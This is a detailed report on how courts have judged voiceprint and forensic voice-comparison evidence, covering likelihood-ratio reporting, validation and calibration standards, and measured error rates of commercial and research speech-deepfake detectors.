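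The judges preferred to rely on the trial process to test the voiceprint evidence. The jurors had heard the tapes and seen the spectrograms, and the judges thought that matching the patterns was simple enough for jurors to evaluate. The defense could cross-examine the expert and call its own, and the trial judge had told the jurors that they could reject the expert's opinion.

A juror who sees that two spectrograms look alike can't tell how often two strangers' spectrograms look just as similar. Only experiments can establish that, and Eldridge pointed out that juries and judges can't run them. He expected one jury to accept the method and the next, in the same courthouse, to reject it. He also contrasted the voiceprint experts, who disagreed about whether the method worked at all, with psychiatrists, who may disagree about a diagnosis but agree that diagnosis is possible.

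Cross-examination also works poorly without an independent expert to suggest questions. The D.C. Circuit valued the *Frye* test partly because a generally accepted method has enough experts for both sides to find one. Defendants in voiceprint cases often had no expert. Nash told a California court in 1973 that nobody had testified against the reliability of voiceprints in about 80 percent of the 25 cases in which judges had admitted them.

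The defendant in *Lykus*, accused of kidnapping and murdering a thirteen-year-old boy, did have an expert, the speech scientist Louis Gerstman. Gerstman told the jury that only 36 of Tosi's thousands of tests resembled courtroom conditions, and that the error rate in those was 16⅔ percent. He concluded that the defendant had not made the ransom call, while Nash testified that he had. The jurors never learned that the FBI's laboratory had also compared the voices and reached no definite conclusion. The bureau had withheld its report from the district attorney, even though a judge had granted the defense's request for the FBI's scientific tests.

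The defendant obtained the report decades later. In *Commonwealth v. Lykus* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court let the conviction stand because the other evidence was overwhelming. Seven people had recognized the defendant's voice, and he had known where the ransom money was. The court also thought the report would have helped the defense little, since it noted similarities between the voices. Still, jurors choosing between two confident experts would have had good reason to want to know that a third examiner was unsure.

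### How the admitting courts judged reliability

The judges in *Williams* did not simply leave everything to the jury. Fifteen years before *Daubert*, they assessed the method's reliability themselves, using five factors:

- its potential error rate
- the existence of standards
- the care with which examiners used it, and whether it lent itself to abuse
- its resemblance to methods that courts already accepted, such as handwriting comparison
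- "failsafe" characteristics, meaning that mistakes would tend to help the accused

These factors are sensible, but the evidence for most of them was thin. For the error rate, the judges cited Tosi's figure of 6.3 percent false identifications, or 2.4 percent without the doubtful comparisons. Those figures came from some of the hardest conditions he had tested, but real cases could be harder.

The standard was a rule of the examiners' own association, which required ten matches for a positive identification. The expert in *Williams* found thirteen. In *Reed*, the examiner applied the same minimum, apparently regardless of how many words he compared. He selected 138 of the 2,162 words on the tapes, and he used a second set of voice samples because the first had given an inconclusive result. The more words an examiner compares, the easier it is to find ten matches. The rule could have protected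 defendants only if someone had measured how often recordings of two different speakers produced ten matches.

The judges cited as evidence of care that the expert in *Williams* had reached no conclusion in 76 percent of his 200 cases. Hennessey also thought the most important safeguard was that examiners were free not to decide. But Nash's figures in *Lykus* show he had given a definite answer for about 2,400 of 3,300 voices, nearly three-quarters. Caution depended on the examiner, so it was weak evidence about the method.

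According to the failsafe argument, a bad recording or a change in the speaker's condition would make two samples of one voice look different, and so would rarely incriminate an innocent person. Tosi's results only partly supported this, because false identifications also increased when the recordings came from different days.

By the time the Seventh Circuit decided *United States v. Smith* (1989), judges had many more error rates to choose from. Tamara and Tanya Smith, identical twins, had phoned banks and posed as employees to arrange fraudulent transfers. The government's expert, Hirotaka Nakasone, compared the calls with both sisters' voices and cited false identification rates of 2.4 percent from Tosi's study and 0.31 percent from the FBI's survey of its own cases. On cross-examination he acknowledged two other studies that reported error rates of 62.7 and 83.33 percent. He also agreed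 that nobody had tested the method on Black women like the two defendants, and that its basic premise about differences between speakers was still an assumption.

The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to admit his testimony, reasoning that a method need not be infallible or unanimously accepted. That is true, but it doesn't show which of these very different rates applied to twin sisters on a telephone, and even Kersta's examiners had sometimes confused twins.

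### Rulings that relied on other rulings

Courts also cited one another's decisions as evidence that the method worked. The judges in *Hodo* relied partly on the trial ruling in the Washington shooting case, which the D.C. Circuit disapproved the following year in *Addison*. They also relied on Tosi's list of scientists who now agreed with him, which included Ladefoged. When *Hodo* went to trial, Ladefoged testified for the defense, and the judge excluded the voiceprint. The trial judge in *Kelly* cited both *Hodo* and the Washington trial ruling when he admitted Nash's testimony. On appeal, the California Supreme Court reviewed the conflicting decisions and held that they did not establish the method's reliability.

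In *Smith*, the Seventh Circuit said it was joining three other federal appeals courts that had admitted voiceprints under *Frye*. But one of those courts, in *Williams*, had expressly relied on its own evaluation instead, and Eldridge had noted that the other two did not seem to have applied *Frye* either. The 22 rulings for admission were therefore not all independent assessments of the science.

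### The case for admitting voiceprints

The courts that admitted voiceprints still had a reasonable case. Juries routinely hear victims, police officers and acquaintances identify voices, and nobody asks for those witnesses' error rates. The Seventh Circuit pointed out that this kind of testimony was admissible. Excluding an expert may also leave jurors to compare the voices themselves. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal judge excluded a voice expert because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to make the comparison. Morrison and Thompson think this confidence was misplaced, since ordinary listeners vary widely in accuracy and overestimate their ability. A trained examiner might well have been more accurate.

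Excluding voiceprint evidence can hurt defendants too. In *United States v. Maivia* (1990), the government tried to exclude a spectrogram expert's testimony, arguing that the method was not sufficiently accepted, a year after it had successfully defended the method in *Smith*. The judge denied the motion.

Most of these convictions did not depend on the voiceprint either. Hennessey urged judges to be especially careful when there was no other voice identification, or when the rest of the evidence could not support a conviction. This limit was sensible because weak evidence can still help a jury that knows how weak it is.

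But experts often didn't present it as weak. In *Hodo*, Nash said he was convinced beyond any doubt that the voice could not belong to any other human being. No experiment supported that degree of certainty. Jurors know from experience that an ordinary witness who claims to recognize a voice can be wrong, but they had no such experience with spectrograms.

### How *Daubert* ended the dispute

Judges still disagreed about voiceprints after the 1979 report. In *Windmere v. International Insurance Co.*, the court excluded them because nobody had established their reliability (Fletcher, 1988, *Evidence -- Voice Spectrography*). The courts in *Smith* and *Maivia* admitted them soon afterwards.

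*Daubert* at first looked likely to help the method, since general acceptance was no longer essential. The Supreme Court had also cited *Smith* as an example of a court considering error rates, and *Williams* as an example of one considering standards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Admissibility Of Spectrograms (Voice Prints)*, a page from its manual for prosecutors, questioned whether *Addison* was still valid. In *State v. Coon* (1999), Alaska's Supreme Court applied *Daubert* and admitted voiceprint evidence. A federal appeals court excluded it the next year in *United States v. Bahena*. Both courts said their decisions applied only to the case before them.

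The turning point was *United States v. Angleton* (2003). The defense offered voiceprint evidence, and the federal judge excluded it after an extensive hearing. He found that scientists did not widely accept the method and that its error rates "are unknown and vary widely depending on the conditions". The judges in *Williams* had also considered the error rate, but they took one study's result as the rate for the method. The judge in *Angleton* treated the variation between conditions as a reason in itself to exclude the evidence, much as the 1979 committee had argued.

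The failsafe argument would not have helped the defense much in such a case, because if poor recordings tend to make one speaker look like two, a finding that the voices differ is the finding most likely to be wrong.

Courts in Louisiana, Michigan and Vermont excluded voiceprints over the next six years. In 2017, Morrison and Thompson found no reported case since *Angleton* in which voiceprints had survived a *Daubert* challenge. Voiceprints disappeared partly because of such rulings and partly because fewer people offered them as evidence. The FBI stopped using them in court after the 1979 report, and the number of reported cases gradually fell.

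The bureau kept using spectrograms in investigations until 2011, when it switched to automatic systems, again only for investigations. Morrison and Thompson learned this from Nakasone, the government's expert in *Smith*, who had become a senior scientist at the FBI. Detectives can use a method that isn't reliable enough for a jury, as long as they check its leads against other evidence before anyone acts on them.

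### What carries over to a new technique

The history of voiceprints gives judges good reason to distrust any single error rate for a detector of synthetic speech. They need the rate for recordings like the one in dispute. The reliability of voiceprints varied from case to case. Eldridge reached the right result, but he was wrong that a technique's reliability does not vary in this way, which was his reason for saying courts needed a uniform rule. A detector's reliability also varies, depending on the phone line, the length of the recording and the system that generated the speech. A ruling that detectors in general are reliable, or unreliable, would therefore be a poor guide to the next case. It would also go out of date sooner than the voiceprint rulings did, because speech generators keep changing.

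Courts will again have to decide whose acceptance counts. Companies that sell detectors and examiners who use them know things that outsiders don't, but like Kersta and Nash, they have a stake in the method's acceptance. A court should also hear from independent researchers who can evaluate the tests.

Cross-examination is likely to be less effective for detectors than it was for voiceprints. Jurors could look at two spectrograms and listen to the tapes, but a detector may give them only a number, and its developers may not know which features of the sound produced it. A court also cannot assume that a detector's mistakes will favor the accused. The three detectors that Staněk and colleagues examined tended to give high scores, which indicate fake speech, to heavily compressed genuine recordings. That error would help a defendant who claims that an incriminating recording is fake but hurt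 one whose alibi depends on a genuine recording.

Detectors are easier to test than voiceprint examiners were. Examiners relied on unwritten judgment, and Tosi needed 29 trained people and two years to test it. A laboratory can run a fixed version of a detector on thousands of recordings of known origin and get the same scores each time. Courts therefore have less reason to excuse a missing error rate than they did in the 1970s.

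## What must forensic voice comparison show today?

Under current standards, a forensic voice examiner reports how strongly two recordings support the hypothesis that the same person is speaking over the hypothesis that different people are, rather than telling a court that the voices are the same. The examiner also backs the result with tests on similar recordings. Many examiners still work differently, and most of the standards are only recommendations. But the standards address the main failure of voiceprints, which was that nobody could say how often examiners were wrong on recordings like those in a particular case.

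### From "the same voice" to a likelihood ratio

An examiner usually compares a recording of an unknown speaker with one of a suspect. The measured properties of the two voices are the evidence. The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of that evidence if the suspect was the speaker, divided by its probability if the speaker was someone else:

LR = P(evidence | same speaker) ÷ P(evidence | different speakers)

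The vertical bar means "given". A ratio above 1 supports "same speaker", one below 1 supports "different speakers", and a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither. The top of the fraction measures similarity, or how well the unknown voice fits the suspect. The bottom measures typicality, or how well the unknown voice would fit other people.

Morrison and Thompson use hair color to show why both halves of the ratio matter. Suppose that reliable witnesses saw a blond offender, and the suspect is blond. The top number is 100 percent wherever the crime took place. If the crime was in Stockholm, where perhaps 80 percent of people are blond, the ratio is 100/80, or 1.25, which is hardly evidence. In Beijing, where the figure might be 1 percent, the ratio is 100. Voiceprint examiners who counted points of similarity did not account for how common those similarities were in the population.

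Voices are harder to compare than hair. One person's speech varies, so the top number is always well below 100 percent, and the examiner has to estimate both numbers from recordings.

The likelihood ratio is not the probability that the suspect was the speaker. To work that out, a juror also needs prior odds, the odds of the hypothesis before counting this evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior odds, the odds after counting it:

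prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Suppose that 1,000 people in Beijing, including the suspect, could have committed the crime, and that there is no other evidence against any of them. The prior odds against the suspect are about 1 to 1,000. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 percent. Counting people gives the same answer, because about 10 of the other 999 are blond, so the suspect is one of about 11 candidates. But if other evidence had already ruled out everyone except the suspect and one other person, the prior odds would be 1 to 1, and the same likelihood ratio would make the probability about 99 percent.

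The prior odds depend on the rest of the case, which the jury must weigh. An examiner who testifies to a "95 percent probability" that the suspect was speaking has assumed some prior odds, probably without noticing. Morrison and Thompson point out that the old scale from "identification" to "elimination" has the same flaw, because its seven opinions are posterior probabilities expressed in words.

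### Who else could have been speaking

The bottom half of the ratio depends on who counts as "someone else". This relevant population is the people who could plausibly have been speaking if the suspect was not. Morrison and Thompson give the example of an unknown speaker and a suspect who both say "car" without the "r". This is a noticeable coincidence among Americans in general, but much less of one among people from Boston. If both sides agree that the speaker had a Boston accent, the right population is people with Boston accents, because the jurors can hear the accent for themselves and a ratio based on the whole country would lead them to count it twice.

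The examiner has to define the population of possible speakers from the unknown speaker's recording, which usually reveals the language, the speaker's sex and the broad accent. Facts about the suspect don't help. If the suspect is 30, that doesn't show that the unknown speaker was 30, and nobody can judge age that exactly from a voice. The defense does not have to suggest who else might have been speaking, so the examiner often has to choose the population. The court needs to know which one the examiner chose, because a ratio calculated for the wrong population does not measure the strength of the evidence in the case.

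### Testing the method on recordings like those in the case

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed advice on validation. After choosing a population, the examiner describes the conditions of both recordings. The speaker may be whispering, shouting, frightened, ill or disguising the voice. Recording conditions include background noise, distance from the microphone, the type of phone line and how heavily software has compressed the file. The amount of speech and the time between the two recordings also matter. The critics of Oscar Tosi's voiceprint study complained in 1973 that he had left many of these factors untested.

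The examiner then finds or makes recordings of other people from the same population and arranges them in pairs, some of the same speaker and some of different speakers. In each pair, one recording must resemble the unknown speaker's and the other the suspect's. If the case involves a noisy mobile call and a quiet police interview, every pair needs one of each. Morrison and Thompson expect a useful test to need at least tens of same-speaker pairs. None of the speakers may appear in the recordings used to train the system, because it would do better on voices it had already processed.

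Next, the examiner runs every pair through the complete method without knowing the answers. Anyone who chooses the passages to compare or makes the final decision is part of the method and must take part in the test. Testing the software alone would not show how accurate the software and that person are together.

Morrison and Thompson recommend fixing the method before this test and comparing the case recordings only afterwards. Repeatedly adjusting the method and retesting it would tailor it to the test recordings and produce a misleadingly low error rate. An examiner who had already compared the case recordings might also be tempted to adjust the method until it gave the expected answer.

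A laboratory does not need to run a new validation for every case. Morrison and colleagues accept an earlier validation if its population and conditions were similar enough to those of the current case, or an estimate based on several earlier validations. If no suitable validation exists and the laboratory cannot carry one out, they recommend ending the examination without comparing the recordings.

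The examiner has to judge what counts as "similar enough" and should tell the court that this is a judgment. It leaves less room for bias than a direct opinion about who was speaking, because the examiner makes it before seeing the result. The report should also describe the test recordings so that another expert can challenge the examiner's choice.

### Calibration and the log-likelihood-ratio cost

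Voice comparison software usually begins by giving each pair of recordings a score that has no fixed meaning. A final stage converts the score into a likelihood ratio, using the scores of other pairs whose speakers are known. Fitting this stage is called calibration. In a well-calibrated system, a ratio of 100 occurs about 100 times as often for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs.

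A system can separate speakers well and still overstate the strength of its evidence. Imagine a system that reports only two values, a high one when the voices seem to match and a low one when they don't. In a test on 100 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs, it reports the high value for 95 of the first group and 5 of the second. A high value is therefore 95/5, or 19, times as common when the speaker is the same, so the system should report a ratio of 19 for a high value and 1/19 for a low one. But the developer could label the two values "1,000" and "1/1,000", or "1 billion" and "1/1 billion", and the system would still make the same errors and have the same equal error rate of 5 percent.

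The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, is a measure that penalizes such exaggeration. Each test result receives a cost:

- for a same-speaker pair, log₂(1 + 1/LR)
- for a different-speaker pair, log₂(1 + LR)

Cllr is the average of the mean cost for same-speaker pairs and the mean cost for different-speaker pairs. A ratio of 1 always costs exactly 1. A same-speaker pair that receives a ratio of 100 costs only 0.014, but one that receives 1/100 costs 6.7, so a confident mistake is expensive. For the imaginary system, the three sets of labels give these results:

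| Ratios reported | Equal error rate | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and 1/19 | 5% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 and 1/1,000 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 1 billion and 1/1 billion | 5% | 1.49 |

A system that ignored the recordings and always reported a ratio of 1 would have a Cllr of 1. The version in the bottom row has a Cllr above 1, although it sorts 95 percent of pairs correctly. The middle version has a Cllr well below 1, yet it overstates the evidence more than fiftyfold. So a Cllr below 1 does not guarantee good calibration, as Morrison and colleagues warn. They also ask for a Tippett plot, a graph of all the ratios from the test, which can show whether the ratios are generally too high, too low or too extreme. If the system is poorly calibrated, they recommend fixing it or stopping.

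They set no stricter pass mark than a Cllr of 1. A poor but well-calibrated system reports likelihood ratios close to 1, which correctly indicate that the evidence is weak, and several weak but independent pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. This reasoning is sound as long as the court hears the ratio itself. It doesn't apply to a bank or a newsroom that turns the result into a yes or no, because that answer doesn't show how weak the evidence is.

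Cllr is an average, so the examiner also has to check the result in the individual case. If the test produced likelihood ratios between 1/1,000 and 100 but the case recordings give 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would suspect a mistake, such as a badly chosen population.

### Which standards apply in 2026

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) issued two relevant guidelines in 2015. One recommends that experts in all forensic fields use likelihood ratios when giving their opinions. The other covers speaker recognition by software, including Cllr, Tippett plots and proficiency tests. Malinka and colleagues still cited the second in 2026 as the guideline for forensic speaker recognition.

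In September 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published a report on forensic methods in which an examiner judges whether two samples match, such as fingerprint and firearm comparison. The council held that such a method is valid only if studies have measured how often examiners are wrong on samples of known origin, and that experience is no substitute for these studies. It did not review voice comparison, but Morrison and Thompson broadly agreed with its approach. The FBI's voiceprint survey would have failed the council's requirement because it relied on real cases.

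The 2021 consensus is the most specific of these documents, but it is not an official standard. It has thirteen authors, two of them anonymous, and seven other supporters. It applies only to systems that produce numerical likelihood ratios, and the organizers mostly invited people with experience validating such systems or with validation in general. A court would not find that all voice examiners accept it. Morrison and Thompson conceded in 2017 that practitioners may generally accept methods based on personal judgment, whereas researchers overwhelmingly favor measurement, statistical models and testing.

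ISO 21043, an international standard for all forensic sciences, now has five parts. The part on interpretation, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), was first published in June 2025. It covers opinions based directly on human judgment as well as those based on statistical models, so following it doesn't necessarily require software. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) recommends a stricter way to meet the standard, using likelihood ratios that the laboratory has calibrated and validated under casework conditions.

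England and Wales have a forensic science regulator with legal powers, but its statutory code does not yet cover voice comparison. Version 2 of the code, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), came into force on 2 October 2025. It applies to laboratories that recover or process audio, but it excludes "speech and audio analysis". The regulator had earlier told speech laboratories, in an appendix to its *Codes of Practice and Conduct*, to obtain accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories. That appendix predates the regulator's legal powers and is now obsolete. Version 3 of the code is in preparation, and Digital Forensics Magazine (2026) reports signs that speech analysis may be regulated later.

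The Forensic Science Regulator also publishes guidance, which can cover activities outside the code. Its latest guidance on interpretation, *Forensic science activities* (January 2026), recommends that an expert who weighs two competing accounts should normally give a likelihood ratio, in numbers or words. Experts should also take regular tests with known answers, if possible without realizing they are being tested.

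Accreditation doesn't guarantee that an expert's reasoning is sound. In April 2025, the association of European accreditation bodies revised its guidance on assessing expert opinions. In *A response to EA-4/23 INF:2025* (2025), a group of forensic scientists argued that laboratories following the guidance would give courts misleading statements.

### The hearing in *United States v. Ahmed*

In April 2015, prosecutors in a New York terrorism case offered voice comparison evidence against one of the defendants, Muhamed Yusuf. The judge held a hearing to decide whether the testimony met the *Daubert* standard. Morrison and Thompson later studied the expert's report and the transcript. Morrison had advised Yusuf's defense and so was not neutral, but many of their criticisms rest on the expert's own figures and answers.

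The expert compared five phone calls by Yusuf with three recordings of unknown speakers. One was a video of a man with a bandana over his mouth, and the other two were intercepted mobile calls. All were of poor quality and contained between 35 and 82 seconds of speech. In the video and the longer call, the speaker mixed Swedish, Somali and Arabic, but the shorter call contained no Swedish. The expert listened to the voices, measured features such as pitch and speaking rate, and ran a commercial program called Batvox. He then combined the results into what he called a "wholistic judgment" on a nine-level scale.

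Batvox calculated likelihood ratios, but the expert did not report them. For the video, the ratio was 35 at first and rose to 158 after he added recordings meant to correct for differences in recording conditions. He described this second result as "extremely strong support", which on his own scale meant a ratio of a million or more. He said he had relied on his experience with mismatched recordings and on his other analyses. For the shorter call, the ratio was about 1/3, slightly in Yusuf's favor, and the expert discounted it because the recording was poor. Morrison and Thompson did not accuse him of bad faith, but he should have decided whether the recording was usable before he saw the result.

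The comparison recordings also came from the wrong population. The expert had sensibly defined the relevant population as young men from the Stockholm area who spoke Somali and fluent Swedish. But he had no sample of such men, so he gave Batvox about 11,000 phone recordings, which he estimated to include 10 to 20 Somali-Swedish speakers. The program selected the 45 recordings closest to Yusuf's voice. Even if these had included every Somali-Swedish speaker, most of the group would still have been other speakers. The ratio therefore largely compared Yusuf with Swedes who had no Somali accent. A feature that he shared with many other Somali Swedes could have counted as evidence against him in particular.

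Nobody had tested the expert's complete method under realistic conditions. He had given results in 350 to 400 cases, but knew of no blind test that had measured his accuracy. The prosecution listed 55 organizations that owned a copy of Batvox. It also cited the program's high ranking in a 2012 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the manufacturer had entered a research system, not the commercial program. The institute also warns against using its results to choose a product for a particular purpose. Because the expert overrode Batvox, even perfect results for the program would have been little evidence of his own accuracy.

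The judge never ruled on the testimony. Soon after the hearing, the prosecution offered a plea bargain that the defense considered favorable, and the case ended. Morrison and Thompson thought the testimony should have been excluded, but they acknowledged that nobody can know what the judge would have decided.

### When matching recordings are unavailable

*Ahmed* also shows how hard these requirements are to meet. To validate the method properly, the expert would have needed recordings of dozens of young Somali-Swedish men, at least two of each man, made under the right conditions. Police forces may hold suitable recordings from other cases, but according to *Voicing concerns* (2021), data protection guidance leaves the status of forensic speech recordings unclear.

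Laboratories can recreate some conditions, for example by adding noise to a clean recording or passing it through the same kind of phone network. Real fear is harder to recreate, and processing can't add an accent that the speakers don't have.

When examiners refuse to go ahead without suitable recordings, courts lose some evidence that would have been accurate and some that would have helped innocent suspects. Speakers of less common languages and dialects are more likely to lose evidence that could clear them. But without a test, neither the examiner nor the court can tell which results are accurate. The 2021 consensus applies only to evidence for court, so it doesn't stop detectives from using an unvalidated comparison as a lead.

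### Examiners who give their opinion in words

Many examiners listen to the recordings, measure some features and then give a verbal opinion. Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, acknowledge that this approach has been harder to validate than some others. They propose mainly testing the competence of the individual expert. Morrison objected, and they replied in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* that there is more than one acceptable way to show that a method is valid.

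A method doesn't need software to be testable. Suppose an examiner judges 100 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs, and says "strong support for the same speaker" for 40 of the first group and 2 of the second. When this examiner uses the phrase under these conditions, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20. A court could use that number, whereas "strong support" from an untested examiner might mean almost anything. But a competence test can provide a usable number only if its recordings resemble those in the case and there are enough of them to reveal rare mistakes.

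The test also has to cover the particular examiner. Malinka and colleagues asked two practicing Czech examiners to judge by ear whether Czech sentences were genuine or synthetic. One correctly identified all 16 genuine sentences but only 4 of the 16 from complete ElevenLabs clones. The other identified all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic, so an average of their results would describe neither examiner. This test concerned the origin question, which the examiners don't routinely address, and they were unsure of nearly all their wrong answers. Even so, it shows how much two people in the same profession can differ. Only three examiners in the country routinely did this kind of work, so a large study of the profession there would be impossible.

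### When jurors misread the ratio

A juror who hears that the evidence is 100 times more probable if the suspect was speaking than if someone else was may conclude that the suspect is 100 times more likely to be the speaker than not. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which amounts to assuming prior odds of 1 to 1. In the Beijing example, it would turn a probability of 9 percent into 99 percent. Morrison and Thompson report that judges, lawyers on both sides, journalists and forensic experts also make this mistake. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a modest ratio as worthless, even though it could matter when combined with other evidence.

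The UK regulator suggests that reports include a standard warning that the observations may be more probable under one account without that account being more likely to be true, because its truth also depends on the other evidence. The warning is correct but abstract, and some jurors will probably still misunderstand. An expert could make it more concrete by showing what the same likelihood ratio would mean for several prior odds, without recommending any of them.

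Going back to "probable identification" would not solve the problem. Jurors might find the phrase easier to understand, but only because the examiner had chosen the prior odds for them. A misleading conclusion would then be harder for the defense to spot and correct.

### Requirements for any new speech technique

Most of these requirements do not depend on what a technique tries to find out about a recording. A court can ask the same questions about any new way of analyzing speech:

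1. Which two hypotheses does the result compare, and which speakers or recordings does the alternative include?
2. Has anyone tested the complete method, including any human judgment, on recordings of known origin?
3. Did those recordings match the case in language, speaking style, channel, sound quality and length?
4. Did the developers keep the test recordings separate from those they used for training and calibration?
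5. Does the stated strength of the evidence agree with the frequencies in the test?
6. Does the result in this case fall within the range that the test produced?
7. Did the expert settle on the method before analyzing the disputed recording, and disclose every result?
8. Would the expert have declined to give an opinion if no suitable test had been possible?

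## How often are current detectors wrong on unfamiliar speech?

The best detectors now have equal error rates below 1 percent on laboratory recordings that resemble their training data. But many research detectors do little better than guessing on speech collected from social media, and the best of eight commercial detectors in one test of such speech was wrong about 11 percent of the time. Newer products have far lower error rates, but much of the evidence for those rates comes from short clips of people reading English aloud.

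### Laboratory benchmarks

Developers usually compare detectors on ASVspoof, a series of public competitions, each with its own dataset. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) lists 121,461 recordings of 107 speakers in the main 2019 dataset. Detectors train on synthetic speech from six methods, and the final evaluation uses thirteen others, so the test includes some unfamiliar generators. But it has no speech sent over phone lines or internet calls, which the organizers added only in 2021. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) reports that XLSR-AASIST, a standard research detector, has an equal error rate of 0.5 percent on the 2019 evaluation.

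The ASVspoof 5 dataset, released in 2024, has about a million recordings of 1,922 speakers and uses 32 synthesis tools. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report an equal error rate of 0.14 percent on 680,774 evaluation recordings for ARCAS 290M, a detector that their company sells. They give 0.38 to 0.79 percent for other commercial detectors, and 5.5 percent for the system that the company Reality Defender entered in the 2024 competition. Some of this improvement is surely real, but developers have had two years to study the public dataset, so a low error rate on it is no longer strong evidence that a detector will be accurate on unfamiliar speech.

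The 2021 competition showed that results on a familiar test can be misleading. For 42 days, teams improved their detectors against one set of recordings, and the best system's equal error rate steadily fell. On day 43, the organizers switched to the final evaluation set, which had new synthesis methods and kinds of compression. The error rate jumped above its first-day level, according to *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025).

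### Speech from real use

In 2022 researchers released In-the-Wild, a collection of 31,752 genuine and synthetic recordings of 58 public figures. The detector XLSR-AASIST has an equal error rate of 11.0 percent on this collection, 22 times its rate on the 2019 laboratory data, and newer collections are even harder for detectors.

| Recordings | Detectors | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | XLSR-AASIST | 0.5% |
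| ASVspoof 5 | ARCAS 290M | 0.14% |
| ASVspoof 5 | Other commercial detectors | 0.38–0.79% |
| In-the-Wild | XLSR-AASIST | 11.0% |
| ML-ITW (social media, 14 languages) | 11 research detectors | 40.5–50.0% |
| EchoFake (speech replayed through loudspeakers) | Research detectors | 37.8–56.2% |

The last two rows come from *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), which summarizes other researchers' results. Guessing would give an equal error rate of 50 percent. A higher rate means that the detector tended to rate genuine recordings as more likely to be fake than the fake ones. The EchoFake result matters even when nobody is trying to fool a detector, because people often copy a voice message by playing it on one phone and recording it with another.

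Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of material that circulated in 2024, is one of the few public tests of commercial detectors on real-world recordings. The best of eight commercial audio detectors classified 89 percent of the recordings correctly. Open detectors, which anyone can download, lost about 48 percent of their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic recording scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a nearly perfect AUC is close to guessing.

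*Speech DF Arena*, a leaderboard covering 12 open and 3 proprietary detectors on 14 datasets, also found high error rates outside the detectors' training conditions. No detector was best on every dataset.

With recordings collected from real use, unlike laboratory datasets, somebody has to work out afterwards which ones are synthetic. The most convincing fakes may never be identified, in which case they would be missing from the collection or labelled "genuine". The true miss rate could therefore be higher than the measured one. The FBI's survey of its own voiceprint cases had a similar limitation, because it could not count undiscovered mistakes.

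### Commercial products

Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, regularly publishes a comparison of detectors. Its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* reported the first results in May 2026, for four commercial and four open detectors. Resemble AI's product was right on 98.05 percent of the clips and Aurigin AI's on 96.75 percent. The four open detectors, all trained on ASVspoof 2019, scored between 48 and 63 percent.

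The test has 4,524 English clips averaging just under five seconds. Half are genuine and half come from about 25 speech generators, including commercial voice-cloning services. By October the comparison covered 28 systems, and 13 were at least 95 percent accurate. The table shows figures from Selvarajan and colleagues for eight of the 28.

| Detector | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses | Clips rejected |
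|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M (Neural Defend) | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| DETECT-World (Resemble AI) | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Corsound AI | 87.79% | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | 17.2% |
| AntiDeepfake (open) | 70.47% | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019 (open) | 48.17% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 0% |

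ARCAS made three errors in the whole test. With so few errors, its true error rate on clips like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.20 percent. At the other extreme, Reality Defender labeled more than half of the genuine clips synthetic and did not score any clip shorter than 1.5 seconds. But Reality Defender's figures are the same as in May, so they may not reflect the product the company sells now.

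Podonos's test is much better evidence than a vendor's test of its own product because Podonos keeps the correct answers secret, but it isn't fully independent. In May, Podonos ran the commercial detectors itself. Now vendors download the clips, run their own detectors and send in the answers. Since October, each vendor has also seen its result before deciding whether to publish it, so vendors can withhold bad results. The genuine clips come from three public collections, and a vendor could in principle identify them by searching those collections, though there is no sign that any vendor has. Resemble AI, which led the first three rounds, also makes one of the speech generators in the test and has used Podonos to evaluate its generators.

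A bigger problem for most users is that the genuine speech in all three collections comes from people reading aloud. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent on such clips is a poor guide to how often the detector would reject a bank customer calling from a moving car. Podonos has prepared telephone versions of the same clips but had published no results for them by November 2026.

A second public comparison, DFBench's *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025* (2025), found a higher false-alarm rate for one of the same vendors, Resemble AI. The company's detector came first with 96.7 percent accuracy but called 5.6 percent of genuine recordings synthetic. On the Podonos clips, its older product had a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent and its newer one 0.7 percent. In DFBench, the detector was also wrong more often on WEBM files (5.3 percent) than on WAV files (1.9 percent).

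### What happens to a fixed threshold

Podonos scores each detector at its default threshold, which most customers would probably use. Some of the poor results may therefore come from a badly placed threshold. AntiDeepfake had only 0.4 percent false alarms but missed 58.6 percent of the synthetic clips, so a lower threshold would probably have worked better. AASIST's problem is more basic, because it flagged 52.6 percent of the genuine clips and only 48.9 percent of the synthetic ones, which makes its verdicts at that threshold no better than chance.

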